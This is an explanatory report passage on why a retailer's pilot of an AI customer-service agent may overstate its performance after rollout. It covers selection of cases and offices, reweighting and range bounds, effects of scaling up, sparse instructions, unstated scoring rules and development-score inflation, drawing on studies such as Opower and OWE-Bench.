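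The assumption about recorded characteristics fails if whoever picks the cases uses unrecorded information. Suppose half of all billing disputes involve a single invoice, on which the agent succeeds 90% of the time, and half involve several, on which it succeeds 50% of the time. The average success rate is 70%. If team leaders fill 80% of the pilot's disputes with single-invoice ones, the pilot's success rate will be 82%, and reweighting will apply that inflated rate to all billing disputes, which are 20% of the workload. If the retailer's records show the number of invoices, it can correct the error by treating single-invoice and multiple-invoice disputes as separate classes. But if the team leaders chose cases by how angry the customer sounded, and nobody wrote that down, no calculation can correct the error. The range of 77.5% to 87.5% would be wrong too, because it covers the worst case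 only for complaints and assumes the other three success rates are correct.

Dahabreh and colleagues call this a strong assumption that trial data can't test, so analysts have to defend it from knowledge of the subject. Hotz and colleagues could check something close to it because they had data from four American training programmes of the 1980s, each of which had assigned people at random. They compared people in different places who had received no training. Adjusting for past earnings and personal characteristics removed many of the differences among people who had worked in the previous year, but worked less well for those who hadn't. If the same is true of customers, the retailer should trust its reweighting more for those with a long order history than for new ones, about whom it has little data.

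### What an exclusion rule does

Instead of multiplying success rates by new shares, the analyst can count each pilot case more or less than once. This is equivalent, and it makes the overlap assumption easier to see. Simple requests make up 50% of the workload and 80% of the pilot, so each counts as 50/80, or 0.625 of a case. Each billing dispute counts as 20/10, or two cases. The weight for complaints would be 10/0, which is undefined because the pilot contains no complaints. Collecting more of the other requests wouldn't change that.

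Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, notes that neither adjusting the results afterwards nor collecting more data on people's characteristics can overcome this problem. Her example is a programme in northern Uganda that gave cash grants to groups of young adults who had applied for them. The grants raised the time recipients spent in vocational training by 337 hours on average. Reweighting the participants to match the region's population on age, education and other characteristics lowered the estimate to 207 hours. Even the lower figure may be wrong for the region, because everyone in the experiment had managed to fill in an application and pass a screening, so reweighting could not account for people without that initiative.

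Excluding cases makes a pilot's results generalize less well only if those cases would have turned out differently. The retailer could leave out every customer whose account number ends in 7 without causing this problem, because the digit has nothing to do with how well the agent does. The scope in the previous section excludes messages in languages other than English, which very likely does make the results generalize less well.

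In Huang's analysis, the size of the error depends on how many cases are missing and how different they are. The agent succeeds on 86.1% of requests across the three tested classes (77.5/0.9) and on 40% of complaints, which make up the untested 10% of the workload. Reporting 86.1% as the success rate for the whole workload would overstate it by 10% × (86.1 − 40), or 4.6 points.

Exclusions can also happen after the pilot starts. Huang counts people who drop out of an experiment as an overlap violation, and customers who leave the chat before the agent has finished are a similar case. If the retailer deletes their conversations as incomplete, it excludes the least patient customers, and perhaps the ones the agent was serving worst.

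Unequal shares do no such harm if the retailer knows them. It could give each class a quarter of the pilot to learn more about complaints. The raw success rate would then be 71.25%, but weighting each class by its share of the real workload would recover the true rate of 81.5%. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use similar weights to estimate how likely an AI system is to fail in a way that its testers haven't yet seen. They require that the ratio between a task's probability in real use and its probability in the test be known and have an upper limit. Beta testers are a difficult case because their tasks may differ from those of later users by an unknown amount. Li, Hays and colleagues keep the ratio down by reserving part of the test for random draws from the real mix. If half of the retailer's pilot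 comes from such draws, no request needs a weight above 2, however the team chooses the other half. The team still has to know the probabilities it used to choose that half.

### Is a range any use?

The range for the retailer comes from a method economists call partial identification. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, explains it using missing outcomes. The average over everyone is the average among people whose outcomes we know, multiplied by their share of the total, plus the average among the rest, multiplied by the rest's share. We can estimate everything in that sum from the data except the average among the rest. For a success rate, that unknown average can be anything from 0 to 100%, so the range is as wide as the missing share. A pilot ten times the size would measure the 77.5% more precisely, but the range would still be 10 points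 wide because the extra cases would include no complaints either.

Many researchers dislike answers of this kind. The statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, later judged the results too large to be useful. The usual alternative is to assume that the missing cases are like the others, which for the retailer means reporting 86.1%. Manski replies that this assumption is rarely credible unless an ideal experiment has randomized which outcomes go missing. Complaints are missing from the pilot because team leaders thought they were hard, so they are not missing at random.

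An analyst can still narrow the range by adding assumptions one at a time. If the retailer assumes that the agent does no better on complaints than on billing disputes, complaints add at most 7 points and the upper end falls to 84.5%. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. The assumption about complaints would seem safe for a human clerk but less safe for an AI system, because AI systems perform so unevenly across tasks. The retailer should report both ranges and state the assumption beside the narrower one.

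### Recording and shadowing the excluded cases

The retailer could calculate a range only because it knew that complaints were 10% of its workload. If team leaders turn cases away without recording them, nobody knows how much of the workload the pilot missed, and the range could be 10 points wide or 40. Dahabreh and colleagues recommend embedding a trial in a larger group and recording the characteristics of everyone in it, including people who decline or are never invited, while collecting outcomes only from participants. For the retailer, this means logging the class, channel, order value and language of every request, whether or not the agent gets it. The retailer can then use the log to work out each type of request's share of the workload, which it needs for reweighting. The log also shows whether, say, the disputes that staff kept involved larger sums than those they passed on.

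A log doesn't show how the agent would have done on the excluded requests. To find out, the retailer can run the agent on them in shadow mode, as the Vietnamese bank did, and have someone judge its proposals while clerks deal with the customers.

It needn't do this for every complaint. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) addresses a related gap in organisations where a person and an agent work on each task together, so nobody sees what either would have done alone. It proposes replaying some tasks with only the person and others with only the agent. A small pilot that tries all three arrangements on the same tasks helps set the probability of each replay to make the best use of a fixed budget. A retailer with little time to judge shadow runs could likewise choose complaints at random, with higher odds for the types it is least sure about, and reweight the results.

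Shadow runs can't settle every case. The agent may need to ask the customer a question, and in shadow mode nobody answers. The retailer also can't observe whether the customer would have written again within 14 days or disputed the charge within 60, as its success criterion requires, because the customer was responding to the clerk. Suppose that out of 100 randomly chosen complaints, the agent's proposal is clearly right in 30 and clearly wrong in 30, while the other 40 depend on how the customer would have reacted. The success rate on complaints is between 30% and 70%, ignoring sampling error, so complaints add between 3 and 7 points to the overall rate. The range for the workload shrinks from 77.5–87.5% to 80.5–84.5%, and an agent that had to reach 80% would now pass.

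The retailer could use the same technique to check the assumption about recorded characteristics. It could shadow a random sample of the billing disputes that team leaders held back and compare the agent's success rate with the pilot's 70%, judging both by the same standard. If the agent succeeds on only 55% of these disputes, the team leaders were choosing on something that the records don't show.

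### Cases that change because the agent exists

The calculation so far treats the workload as fixed, but a rollout can change it. A customer who would never wait 20 minutes on the phone to ask where a parcel is might ask an agent twice a day. Suppose order status questions and simple refunds made up 500 of every 1,000 requests before the rollout, and they double while the other requests stay the same. The agent now handles 1,290 of 1,500 requests correctly, so its success rate rises from 81.5% to 86% even though it hasn't improved at anything. Failures also rise, from 185 to 210. If the retailer planned its staffing from the percentage alone, it would have too few people to deal with them.

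The change could go the other way. If customers hear that the agent grants refunds easily, they may bring doubtful claims that they wouldn't have tried on a clerk. If billing disputes doubled, the success rate would drop to 79.6%, assuming the agent handled the new disputes as well as the old ones. It would probably do worse on them, because some customers would have learned how to word a claim so that it gets approved. Reweighting can account for a larger number of disputes but not for disputes of a new kind.

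*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), which concerns agents that are modified repeatedly, indexes the mix of tasks in deployment by the agent's current state, so a new version can bring a new mix. It measures how far an evaluation is from deployment by the largest gap in expected score between the evaluation's task mix and the deployment mix, across all the versions that might come into use. METR's experiment contains a small real example of a changing mix, in which some developers said that with AI agents they attempted different types of task that suited the AI's strengths.

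A pilot that sends a random one in ten requests to the agent is unlikely to reveal such changes, because customers can't tell in advance whether they will get the agent or a clerk and so have little reason to ask more often. Hotz and colleagues raise the general problem for job training, where enrolling everyone eligible may have a different effect from enrolling a few. If so, they add, even an experiment on a random sample may not give a valid answer for the whole population.

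The retailer could learn more by randomly assigning customers, rather than individual requests, to the agent. It would have the agent handle every request from a random tenth of its customers for several months, and tell those customers about it. It would then compare how often they write, and what they write about, with its other customers. If they send twice as many status questions, the retailer can raise the share of status questions in its workload estimate before the rollout. The pilot would still miss habits that spread only once everyone has the agent, such as customers swapping advice online about how to phrase a refund claim.

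## From the pilot site to other sites

The retailer's scope covers one in ten requests from every office, but firms often start with a single office, because each additional one means connecting the agent to another set of systems and training another team. Suppose the retailer has 40 offices and pilots the agent only in Leeds. The agent does well, but the finance department wants more evidence, so the pilot runs for another six months. The retailer now knows a great deal about Leeds but hardly anything more about Cardiff, because in every extra request the agent read Leeds's billing records and handed hard cases to Leeds's clerks. Reweighting the Leeds results can't supply the missing evidence about other offices.

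A rough formula shows how little the extra requests are worth. Suppose the retailer draws S offices at random, takes n requests from them in total, and uses the result to estimate the average success rate across all its offices. The typical error is about:

√( s²/S + p(1 − p)/n )

Here p is the average success rate, and s is the standard deviation of the offices' true success rates. If p is 80% and s is 8 points, 100 requests from one office give a typical error of 8.9 points. Ten thousand requests from that office reduce the error to 8.0 points, and more requests can't reduce it further. Spreading 100 requests over four offices reduces it to 5.7 points. With only one office, the retailer also can't tell whether s is 8 points or 2.

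The formula assumes that offices are chosen at random, but the first office is usually one that volunteered or that somebody at headquarters had in mind.

### The Opower trials

Allcott stated the two assumptions behind reweighting to test them on a programme from the American company Opower. The programme is a two-page letter that compares a household's energy use with that of its 100 nearest neighbours in houses of similar size, and suggests ways to save. By February 2013, 58 electric utilities had tried it in 111 randomized trials covering 8.6 million households. Researchers seldom run rigorous trials of the same programme at more than a handful of sites.

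At the first ten sites, which had 508,000 households, the letters cut electricity use by an average of 1.71%. Media reports based on early results credited Opower with consistent savings of around 2%. Allcott used detailed household data from those ten sites to predict the average saving at the next 101, adjusting for differences such as house size and electric heating. The later sites actually saved an average of 1.26%. The prediction was too high by 0.41 percentage points with one method of adjustment and by 0.66 with another, or about a third to a half of the actual saving. In a nationwide programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million of electricity.

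Chance does not explain the gap. Savings at individual sites ranged from 0.50% to 2.63%, with a standard deviation of 0.45 points, while the average standard error of a site's result was only 0.18. Adjusting the forecast didn't help, and one adjustment made it worse. Homes with electric heating had saved more at the early sites. The later sites had three times the share of such homes, which raised the adjusted forecast, but savings there were lower.

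The early sites were favourable for several reasons. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to sign up, and their customers responded more strongly to the letters. Many for-profit utilities waited until others had shown that the programme worked and the rules on energy conservation had tightened. Their customers saved less, perhaps because they were less engaged with the company. Within a utility, managers often began with the heaviest users, who have the most to cut, and each later group saved on average about 0.09 points less than the one before.

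Hardly any of the selection between utilities was deliberate. Opower's founders talked to between 50 and 100 utilities, starting with people they knew, and went ahead with the ten that agreed. Neither Opower nor the utilities knew much about where the letters would work best. An even earlier experiment fits the pattern, with researchers hanging similar comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb and finding effects three to six times as large as those at Opower's first ten sites.

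Allcott doesn't fault the utilities for this. If a company can serve only a few sites, or doesn't yet know whether its programme works, it gets the most for its money by starting with the people most likely to respond. But it would be a mistake to treat their results as a forecast for everyone else. Likewise, if Leeds volunteered because its manager likes new tools and its records are in good order, it is a sensible place for the retailer to start, but its results will probably overstate what the agent can do in the other 39 offices.

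Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Allcott points out that an innovative organisation may already have other good programmes, which leave less for a new one to improve. If Leeds had already rewritten its help pages so that customers could solve simple problems themselves, the agent might save less time there than in an office that had not done this.

The analyst could probably correct for only part of this by measuring the sites better. Allcott found that the utilities' recorded characteristics, such as income, ownership and size, explained just under a third of the decline from earlier to later sites. Random selection would have worked much better. Allcott compared averages over randomly chosen sites with averages over the same number of sites taken in the order they joined. Even a fairly small random selection gave a usefully better estimate, and the sites taken in joining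 order didn't come close to matching random selection until only the last 10 to 30 of the 111 sites were missing.

Opower's letters are also easy to move between sites, because little changes except the utility's name and how often they arrive. An agent has to work with each office's own records and software, so agents' results may vary more between sites than Opower's did. Finding out would take dozens of trials of one agent.

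### Two offices that differ in two ways

Even if a firm picks its pilot sites without bias, a small number of sites may differ in more ways than the firm can compare. Several explanations then fit the results equally well but imply different forecasts for the next site. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) works out what a firm can still conclude in that case.

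Their simplest example has two sites and two site characteristics. Suppose the retailer adds Hull to the pilot. Leeds has clean billing records and experienced staff, and Hull has neither. At both offices the retailer assigns requests at random, either to clerks alone or to clerks with the agent, and measures the staff time that the agent saves. The model for the saving at an office is:

τ(c) = τ₀ + c₁θ₁ + c₂θ₂

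Here c₁ is 1 if the office has clean records and 0 if it doesn't, and c₂ is defined the same way for experienced staff. The saving without either is τ₀, and θ₁ and θ₂ are what clean records and experienced staff add to it. Suppose the agent saves 2 minutes per request in Hull, which has neither, and 3.2 in Leeds, which has both. Then τ₀ = 2 and θ₁ + θ₂ = 1.2, a sum that Boyarsky and colleagues call ρ.

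Cardiff has clean records but new staff, so its saving is 2 + θ₁, and the pilot didn't measure θ₁ separately. Clean records might account for the whole 1.2 minutes, or experienced staff might. Clean records might even add 3 minutes while experienced staff take away 1.8 because they check everything the agent does. All of these possibilities fit the results from both offices exactly, and no number of extra requests from Leeds and Hull would rule any of them out.

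To get further, the retailer has to make an assumption. Boyarsky and colleagues cap the size of each effect, at 1 in their example, which for the retailer means that neither characteristic changes the saving by more than a minute in either direction. Since θ₂ is at most 1, θ₁ must be at least 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, and under the same cap it can be at most 1. The agent would therefore save between 2.2 and 3.0 minutes per request in Cardiff. The retailer can go ahead there if the agent has to save 2 minutes to be worth its price, but needs a better argument or another pilot office if it has to save 2.5.

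Like Manski's ranges for missing cases, these bounds are only as credible as the assumptions behind them. The model adds the two effects together, but clean records may matter mainly to new staff, who can't spot a wrong invoice by eye. The retailer can allow for this with a third term, θ₃, that applies only to offices with both characteristics. Under the same cap of one minute on each term, θ₁ can then be as low as 1.2 − 1 − 1 = −0.8. The range for Cardiff widens to between 1.2 and 3.0 minutes, so Cardiff might gain less than either office in the pilot.

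In general, S sites give at most S − 1 independent comparisons. If there are more relevant characteristics than that (including combinations such as clean records with new staff), the data can't determine all of their effects. Whether this matters depends on the new site. If the retailer scored both characteristics on a scale and another office had exactly twice Leeds's score on each, the model would predict its saving exactly, as 2 + 2 × 1.2 = 4.4 minutes, even though that office is far outside the range of the pilot. Cardiff's saving is harder to predict, even though Cardiff looks like a mix of Leeds and Hull.

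Boyarsky and colleagues tried the method on seven randomized trials of microcredit (small loans to poor households), each in a different country. They predicted the effect of access to credit on household revenues in one country from the trials in the other six. Six trials allow only five comparisons, too few to estimate the model's nine terms for interest rates, loan sizes, promotion and their combinations. Capping the size of each effect wasn't enough to show whether credit raised or lowered revenues in Bosnia or Morocco. They then also assumed that higher interest rates don't make credit more beneficial, and that squares and combinations of characteristics matter no more than any single characteristic. This narrowed the predicted range for Bosnia to between 37 and 127 units of revenue, which included the trial's result of 80. For Morocco, where the trial had found 81, the range ran from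 −1,653 to 4,763.

The success in Bosnia is fragile. Dropping any one of the six other countries, or allowing for sampling error, makes the range include zero. In four of seven ways of splitting the data for the estimation, no set of effects was consistent with both the estimates and the assumptions. Boyarsky and colleagues report these checks and recommend them to others. They also advise analysts to choose assumptions before seeing the results and to add them one at a time, so that readers can see which one produced the conclusion. A firm with two or three pilot offices has fewer sites than they did, so it should expect wide ranges.

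### What changes when a programme grows

Public programmes that do well in a small trial often lose some of their benefit when they are extended to a large population, which economists call a "voltage drop". List (2019), in *How Can Experiments Play a Greater Role in Public Policy?*, calls the effect of scaling up "the weakest link in successful evidence-based policy". Al-Ubaydli, Lee and List (2020), in *How can experiments play a greater role in public policy?*, derive twelve proposals from an economic model of scaling. The Australian National University's *Making evidence scalable from the start can prevent policy ‘voltage drops’* summarizes later research and lists false positives, unrepresentative data and unforeseen consequences as the main threats.

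A false positive is a good result that was partly luck. Suppose ten of the retailer's offices each try the agent on 50 requests, and its true success rate is 80% in all of them. By chance alone, the highest rate measured at any office will average about 88%. If the retailer announces that office's result and plans the rollout around it, the success rate will later appear to fall by about eight points, even though the true rate hasn't changed.

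Unforeseen consequences often come from something all the sites share. In the Leeds pilot, the agent might pass 30 billing disputes a day to a central team of specialists, who clear them by evening. If every office used the agent at the same rate, the team would receive 1,200 a day. Customers could then wait weeks for an answer, even if the agent's decisions were as good as in the pilot.

The people who run a pilot may be as unrepresentative as its site. Allcott describes two large trials in the 1990s of an operation on the carotid artery in the neck. Only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the procedure and a record of few deaths could take part. The trials found the operation fairly effective and its use nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. Drugs might have been better for some patients at those hospitals.

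Results also depend on which organisation runs the trial. *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (Deaton and Cartwright, 2018) discusses several examples. In one, a research team ran parallel trials of the same education programme in Kenya, and the version run by the government had a smaller effect than the version run by a charity. A review of many development trials found the same tendency. The people running an agent pilot can be just as exceptional. If two engineers from the vendor sit in the Leeds office and repair a broken connection within the hour, the pilot measures the agent together with their support, and the rollout won't have the eighty engineers needed to provide the same support everywhere.

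*Scaling policy ideas in developing countries* (List, 2025) proposes adding a third group to the usual two in an A/B test, which would receive the programme as it would operate at scale. In Leeds, some requests would go to clerks alone, some to the agent with the engineers at hand, and the rest to the agent with the ordinary staff, training and help desk that the other offices would get. That help desk might take a day to reply. The difference between the two agent groups estimates how much of the result depends on special support. In a single office, the engineers would need some discipline not to help with the third group's problems, so it may be easier to run each arrangement in separate weeks or offices.

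Success at several sites is encouraging but doesn't guarantee success at the next. Deaton and Cartwright describe a programme that Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues tested in six countries. It gave extremely poor people a productive asset, such as goats or chickens, along with training and support. The results were largely positive and lasting everywhere except Honduras, where the chickens died. Another team later tried a similar programme in South India and found no such benefit, because people in the comparison group were getting much the same help from elsewhere. An agent could likewise work well in an office but save no time there if the clerks already had software that did most of the job.

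### Knowing why it works

Deaton and Cartwright object to using the similarity of two places as grounds for carrying a result from one to the other. In their account, a cause usually needs "support factors", other conditions that must be present for it to have its effect. Cash payments to parents who send their children to school work in many countries because most parents want money and don't object to schooling, and there are schools nearby with teachers. Where there is no school, the payments achieve nothing, however closely the families resemble those in the trial.

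Two populations have the same average effect only if the support factors have the same net influence in both, so reweighting works only if the records include those factors. Repeating a success also isn't enough to show that it will carry over to another site. Deaton and Cartwright illustrate this with Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken who expects food whenever the farmer comes, because he has brought it every morning, until he wrings her neck on Christmas morning. A randomized trial would have led her to the same conclusion. She needed to understand why the farmer fed her.

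For the retailer, this means finding out what the agent relies on in Leeds. Suppose the logs show that it settles billing disputes well because Leeds's clerks type a one-line summary of every phone call into the customer's record. The agent would then fail in Cardiff if nobody there wrote such summaries, even if Cardiff matched Leeds in size, customers and software. It might do as well as in Leeds at a small new office with a different billing system, as long as the clerks wrote summaries. A firm can test such an explanation more easily than an economist can, because it can rerun the agent on old cases. The retailer could delete the summaries from copies of Leeds's disputes and see whether the agent's success rate falls.

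But a plausible explanation can still mislead. Allcott had good theoretical reasons for including each household characteristic in the Opower forecast, yet the model did not even predict that later sites would save less. Randomly selecting sites would have given a good estimate of the average effect even if no one knew why the letters worked. Deaton and Cartwright accept this use of trials when the sample is drawn at random from the population of interest and the average is what matters, but they warn that people's reactions to one another can still distort the result.

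The approach a firm needs therefore depends on where it plans to use the agent next. If the retailer plans to use it in its own 40 offices, it can run the pilot in a random sample of them and rely much less on theory. If it has just bought a chain of shops in Portugal, a sample of its British offices won't represent the Portuguese ones, so it has to base its forecast on what the agent depends on and check whether the Portuguese offices have it.

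### What to record and where to pilot

A World Bank article on Allcott's study recommends regularly comparing the places in a trial with the population the programme is ultimately meant for. To do this, the retailer needs to record the same facts about all 40 offices, including those outside the pilot. Its task scope already has a field for data and environment, which could hold the following entries.

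| Site fact | What to write down | Why the result may depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Name and version of the order and billing software | The agent reads and acts through them |
| Records | Share of 100 randomly chosen accounts with missing or conflicting entries | The agent can't settle a dispute from a wrong invoice |
| Working habits | What clerks add to a record, and when | The agent may rely on notes that other offices don't keep |
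| Staff | Years of experience and yearly turnover | Experienced clerks catch more of the agent's errors |
| Starting point | Handling time before the pilot, and the tools clerks already use | A good existing arrangement leaves less to gain |
| Support | Weekly hours of help from the vendor and the project team | The rollout may provide far less |
| Way in | Whether the office volunteered, was assigned or came up in a random draw | Volunteers may be unusually favourable |

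The retailer should then choose pilot offices whose characteristics don't all vary together. Leeds and Hull were a poor pair because one had both clean records and experienced staff and the other had neither. A third office with clean records and new staff would have separated the two effects, if they simply add up. To find out whether the effect of one characteristic depends on the other, the retailer needs a fourth office, with poor records and experienced staff. Five yes-or-no characteristics have 32 possible combinations, and even if their effects simply add up, the retailer needs at least six well-chosen offices to estimate them all. It is usually better to study only the two or three characteristics that seem, from the agent's logs, to matter most.

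The retailer could sort its offices by billing system and quality of records, draw one or two at random from each group, and reweight the results to match the groups' shares of the workload. The random draw protects against bias from characteristics nobody thought to sort by.

Random draws work only if the chosen offices take part. In the 1980s, the planners of a large evaluation of American job training hoped to draw sites at random within 20 groups defined by size, region and programme quality. They approached 200 sites, and 16 eventually agreed. Allcott suggests making an extra effort to recruit reluctant sites, since they may differ from the willing ones in ways that aren't recorded. A retailer can instruct its offices to join, but a ministry that works with independent local authorities often can't. The ministry should at least log which authorities declined and why, and give the first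 few that change their minds as much attention as it gives the volunteers.

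## Instructions and tuning during the pilot

Even if the retailer chooses its offices and cases carefully, the pilot team still writes much of what the agent reads, including the standing instructions that accompany every request. The team may also tidy up the requests themselves. When the agent fails, the team rewrites the instructions and tries again. Any of this can raise the success rate more in the pilot than after the rollout.

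### Context that users won't supply

Suppose a project manager passes the pilot's billing disputes to the agent with a short brief, such as "Compare the February and March invoices, read the call note of 3 March, and refund any duplicate delivery charge." The project manager has already done most of the job by finding the relevant records and working out what a good outcome would be. After the rollout, the agent will get only the customer's message, which might be "why have you charged me twice??"

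OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of removing this kind of help. It collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and asked other experts to compare AI systems' work with a professional's. The prompts normally gave the full context, but one experiment cut them to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5, which newer models have long since overtaken, did worse with the shorter prompts and struggled in particular to work out the missing context.

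Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, compared 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents with 1,229 problem descriptions from two standard benchmarks. Of the real requests, 88% stated only the problem, at most with an extra such as a link or a date, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions. The team then cut 381 benchmark tasks down to what a real request would contain and reworded them casually, without changing the required fix. The success rates of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

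Much of the missing detail made no measurable difference. For bug fixes, including the steps to reproduce the fault and a description of the user's system didn't measurably help, but stating what the program should do instead raised success by 8 points. For new features, explaining why the user wanted them added up to 7 points. Casual wording had only small effects. The retailer therefore can't tell from the length of its pilot requests whether they give the agent too much help. In the project manager's brief, the pointer to the call note probably matters far more than the tidy grammar.

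Kim and colleagues used only the first message of each real session, and users who can answer the agent's questions may lose less. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much asking helps in *LHAW*. They deleted one or two details from tasks that AI models could already do, and let the agent question a simulated user who knew the answers. On one set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every original task at least once in three tries. Its success rate fell to 60.5% with one detail missing and 38.7% with two. Letting it ask questions raised those rates by 13.2 and 41.9 percentage points.

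Those drops are larger than a random omission would cause, because half of the altered tasks in that set were ones that agents had always failed without the missing detail. The simulated user was also more helpful than many customers, who may not know which invoice is wrong. Mentioning a detail vaguely could be worse than leaving it out. When a request mentioned "the file" without saying which, agents often made a confident wrong guess, but when the detail was missing entirely, they were more likely to notice that they needed to ask.

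### Rules that only the scorer knows

The team can also write instructions that are too brief. If the scorer applies a rule that isn't in the instructions, the agent may fail for reasons that have little to do with its ability.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately created an extreme case of incomplete instructions. They wrote 48 computer tasks, such as setting who may open a folder, each with one complete version and six in which something was vague or missing. They tested five models, each with four harnesses (the software around a model that supplies its instructions and tools), for 20,160 runs in total. With complete information, the agents succeeded 76.5% of the time. When the request left out the restrictions, such as which data the agent must not open, the agents completed 77.5% of the tasks but broke a restriction each time, so their success rate was zero.

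The success rate was zero partly because the scorer still applied restrictions the agents hadn't been told about, and the tasks included tools whose use would violate them. But the agents also rarely asked questions. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions they did ask would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing. Missing restrictions are harder to notice than a missing goal because the task still looks complete without them.

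Incomplete requests also changed which systems did best. The two OpenAI models led when they had complete information but came fourth and fifth out of five, on average, when they did not. A firm that compares two agents on carefully written requests could therefore buy the wrong one for its users.

Hinting that a mistake would do a lot of damage may not make agents much more careful. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave coding agents vague instructions for running a company's software systems. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instructions left the target ambiguous, and cues about how far the damage might spread had little effect.

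The researchers in these experiments had at least decided on the right answer, but *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (Vo, Doshi and Sheinin, 2026) describes a business system in which nobody had. A skill is a document that takes an agent through a particular job. One skill in the paper is for dividing a company's revenue among nine software applications according to how much computing each uses. For applications that shared a rented server, the monitoring tool could return a figure for memory, but there was no defensible way to split it between them. The test required the agent to store zero. The skill gave no instruction for this case, and the agents' entries often disagreed with the test.

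Vo and colleagues call this a gap in the specification and say that their results don't prove zero was the right value. They found similar gaps in how to allocate costs and when the agent should read its own entries back from the database. Of 240 runs across two skills, 175 ended with the correct final figures, but 162 of those broke at least one other rule in the test. Not all of these violations were real faults, because some rules flagged tools that hadn't been shown to cause harm.

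The retailer could easily have such a gap. Suppose it allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, but 6% of refund requests concern parcels with no recorded delivery date. For those, the agent counts from the date of dispatch. If the scorer thinks that's reasonable, the agent gets 95% of refund requests right, but if the scorer thinks it should have handed those cases to a clerk, it gets 89% for the same decisions. To find such gaps, the retailer can ask staff to write down the correct outcome for a batch of old requests with missing or conflicting records before the agent sees them. Their decisions should go into both the instructions and the success criterion.

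### How a pilot score becomes a development score

Most teams don't find all the gaps in advance, so they correct the agent as its mistakes appear. Developers call the cases they use to make these corrections development cases. The agent's result on them, the development score, tends to be too high as a forecast of its later performance.

Suppose the agent handles 160 of the pilot's first 200 requests correctly. The team studies the 40 failures, adds a dozen instructions and reruns all 200 requests, and the agent now gets 190 right, or 95%. Of the 30 newly correct requests, 10 come from an instruction to check both invoices, which will also help with future disputes. The other 20 come from instructions that fit individual cases, such as a note about one supplier's misprinted invoice numbers. Only the instruction to check both invoices helps with new requests, so the agent's success rate on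 them will be about 85%. If the longer instructions also make it fail on 2% of all requests, ones it used to get right, the rate will be about 83%.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, November 2026) measured a gap of this kind in engineering work. The benchmark has 26 tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an electric aircraft, and allows 4 to 18 hours for each. The agent can test its work on some cases, and a separate program then scores the finished product on hidden cases. A score of 0 means the product is no better than the starting solution, and 100 is an estimate of what current technology can achieve. Fourteen models made eight attempts at every task.

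On the 21 tasks where the same scoring rule could apply to both sets, the agents' work scored 18 points higher on the visible cases than on the hidden ones. Among the models scored this way, the three strongest averaged 64 on the visible cases and 48 on the hidden ones. The figures don't transfer directly to a customer service pilot, because in this benchmark the AI agents do the tuning, and they tune programs and designs rather than instructions. But a pilot team is in much the same position, since it can see how well its work does on the cases it has and must guess about the rest.

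The agents underestimated the gap between their two scores. Each model read the log of its own attempt and forecast both scores. On average they expected a gap of 5.5 points, less than a third of the real one. Their forecasts were worst on two tasks that required a solution for unfamiliar conditions: detecting faulty bearings from the vibrations of machines absent from the data, and filling in cloud-covered parts of satellite images of new regions. The forecasts for these tasks were between 75 and 82, but the actual scores were between 24 and 33. Every solution to the bearing task had a perfect score on the visible data, so the agents could not have predicted the drop from that score.

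Cole and colleagues point out that hidden cases can be harder than visible ones, or different by design, as in those two tasks, so fitting the work too closely to the visible cases does not explain all of the 18 points. On the nine tasks where they drew visible and hidden cases in the same way, the average gap was 10.6 points. It was at most 3.1 on five of these tasks, but 54 on one that involved compressing a record of database changes. They also chose tasks partly because agents struggled with them, so gaps in ordinary work may be smaller.

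The researchers had new runs of the same model spend another hour on finished work from two of the tasks. They told half of these runs to test every change on the visible cases and keep only real improvements, but those runs did no better than the others. In 80 of the 92 runs that made the work worse, the visible score stayed the same or rose.

Development scores are still useful for choosing between versions. Submitting the attempt with the best visible score out of eight raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over submitting one at random, about half the gain from picking the attempt with the best hidden score. The retailer should therefore keep tuning its agent and comparing versions on old cases, but it needs other cases for the figure it reports.

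Some apparent gains from tuning are luck. If the agent has a 40% chance of handling a certain complaint correctly, it will succeed at least once in five tries 92% of the time, even if the team's edits between tries do nothing. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in software that automatically rewrites an agent's instructions and tools. Agents solved 79% of a set of computer tasks on average with five rounds of rewriting, counting a success in any round. With the original set-up, agents solved 82% in five tries. Tuning on some tasks improved results on other tasks only to a limited extent. A team that reruns its failures should also rerun them the same number of times with the old instructions.

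### Moving instructions to another setting

The retailer may want to take the instructions it perfected in Leeds and use them everywhere. In *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?*, Lin, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested this kind of reuse with playbooks, each a page or so of written rules that a strong AI model derives from another agent's successes and failures. They gave each playbook, unchanged, to agents with different models, tasks and settings.

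In simulated household chores, playbooks helped all the larger models, by up to 23.6 points, when the agents chose their words without randomness. For the smallest model, one playbook raised the success rate on one set of chores by 6.9 points without randomness, but lowered it by 16.0 points when a little randomness was added.

The customer service results are closer to the retailer's problem. Playbooks from an airline, a retailer and a telecom company worked better in the business they came from than in the other two, but only by 1.72 points on average. The researchers tried 135 combinations of playbook, model and business, and only one had a clear effect after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Many of the others had wide margins of error, so they may still have had an effect. In one airline task, which the researchers picked as an illustration, success fell from 62% to 12% because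 the telecom playbook's complaint procedure led the agent to send an unnecessary certificate.

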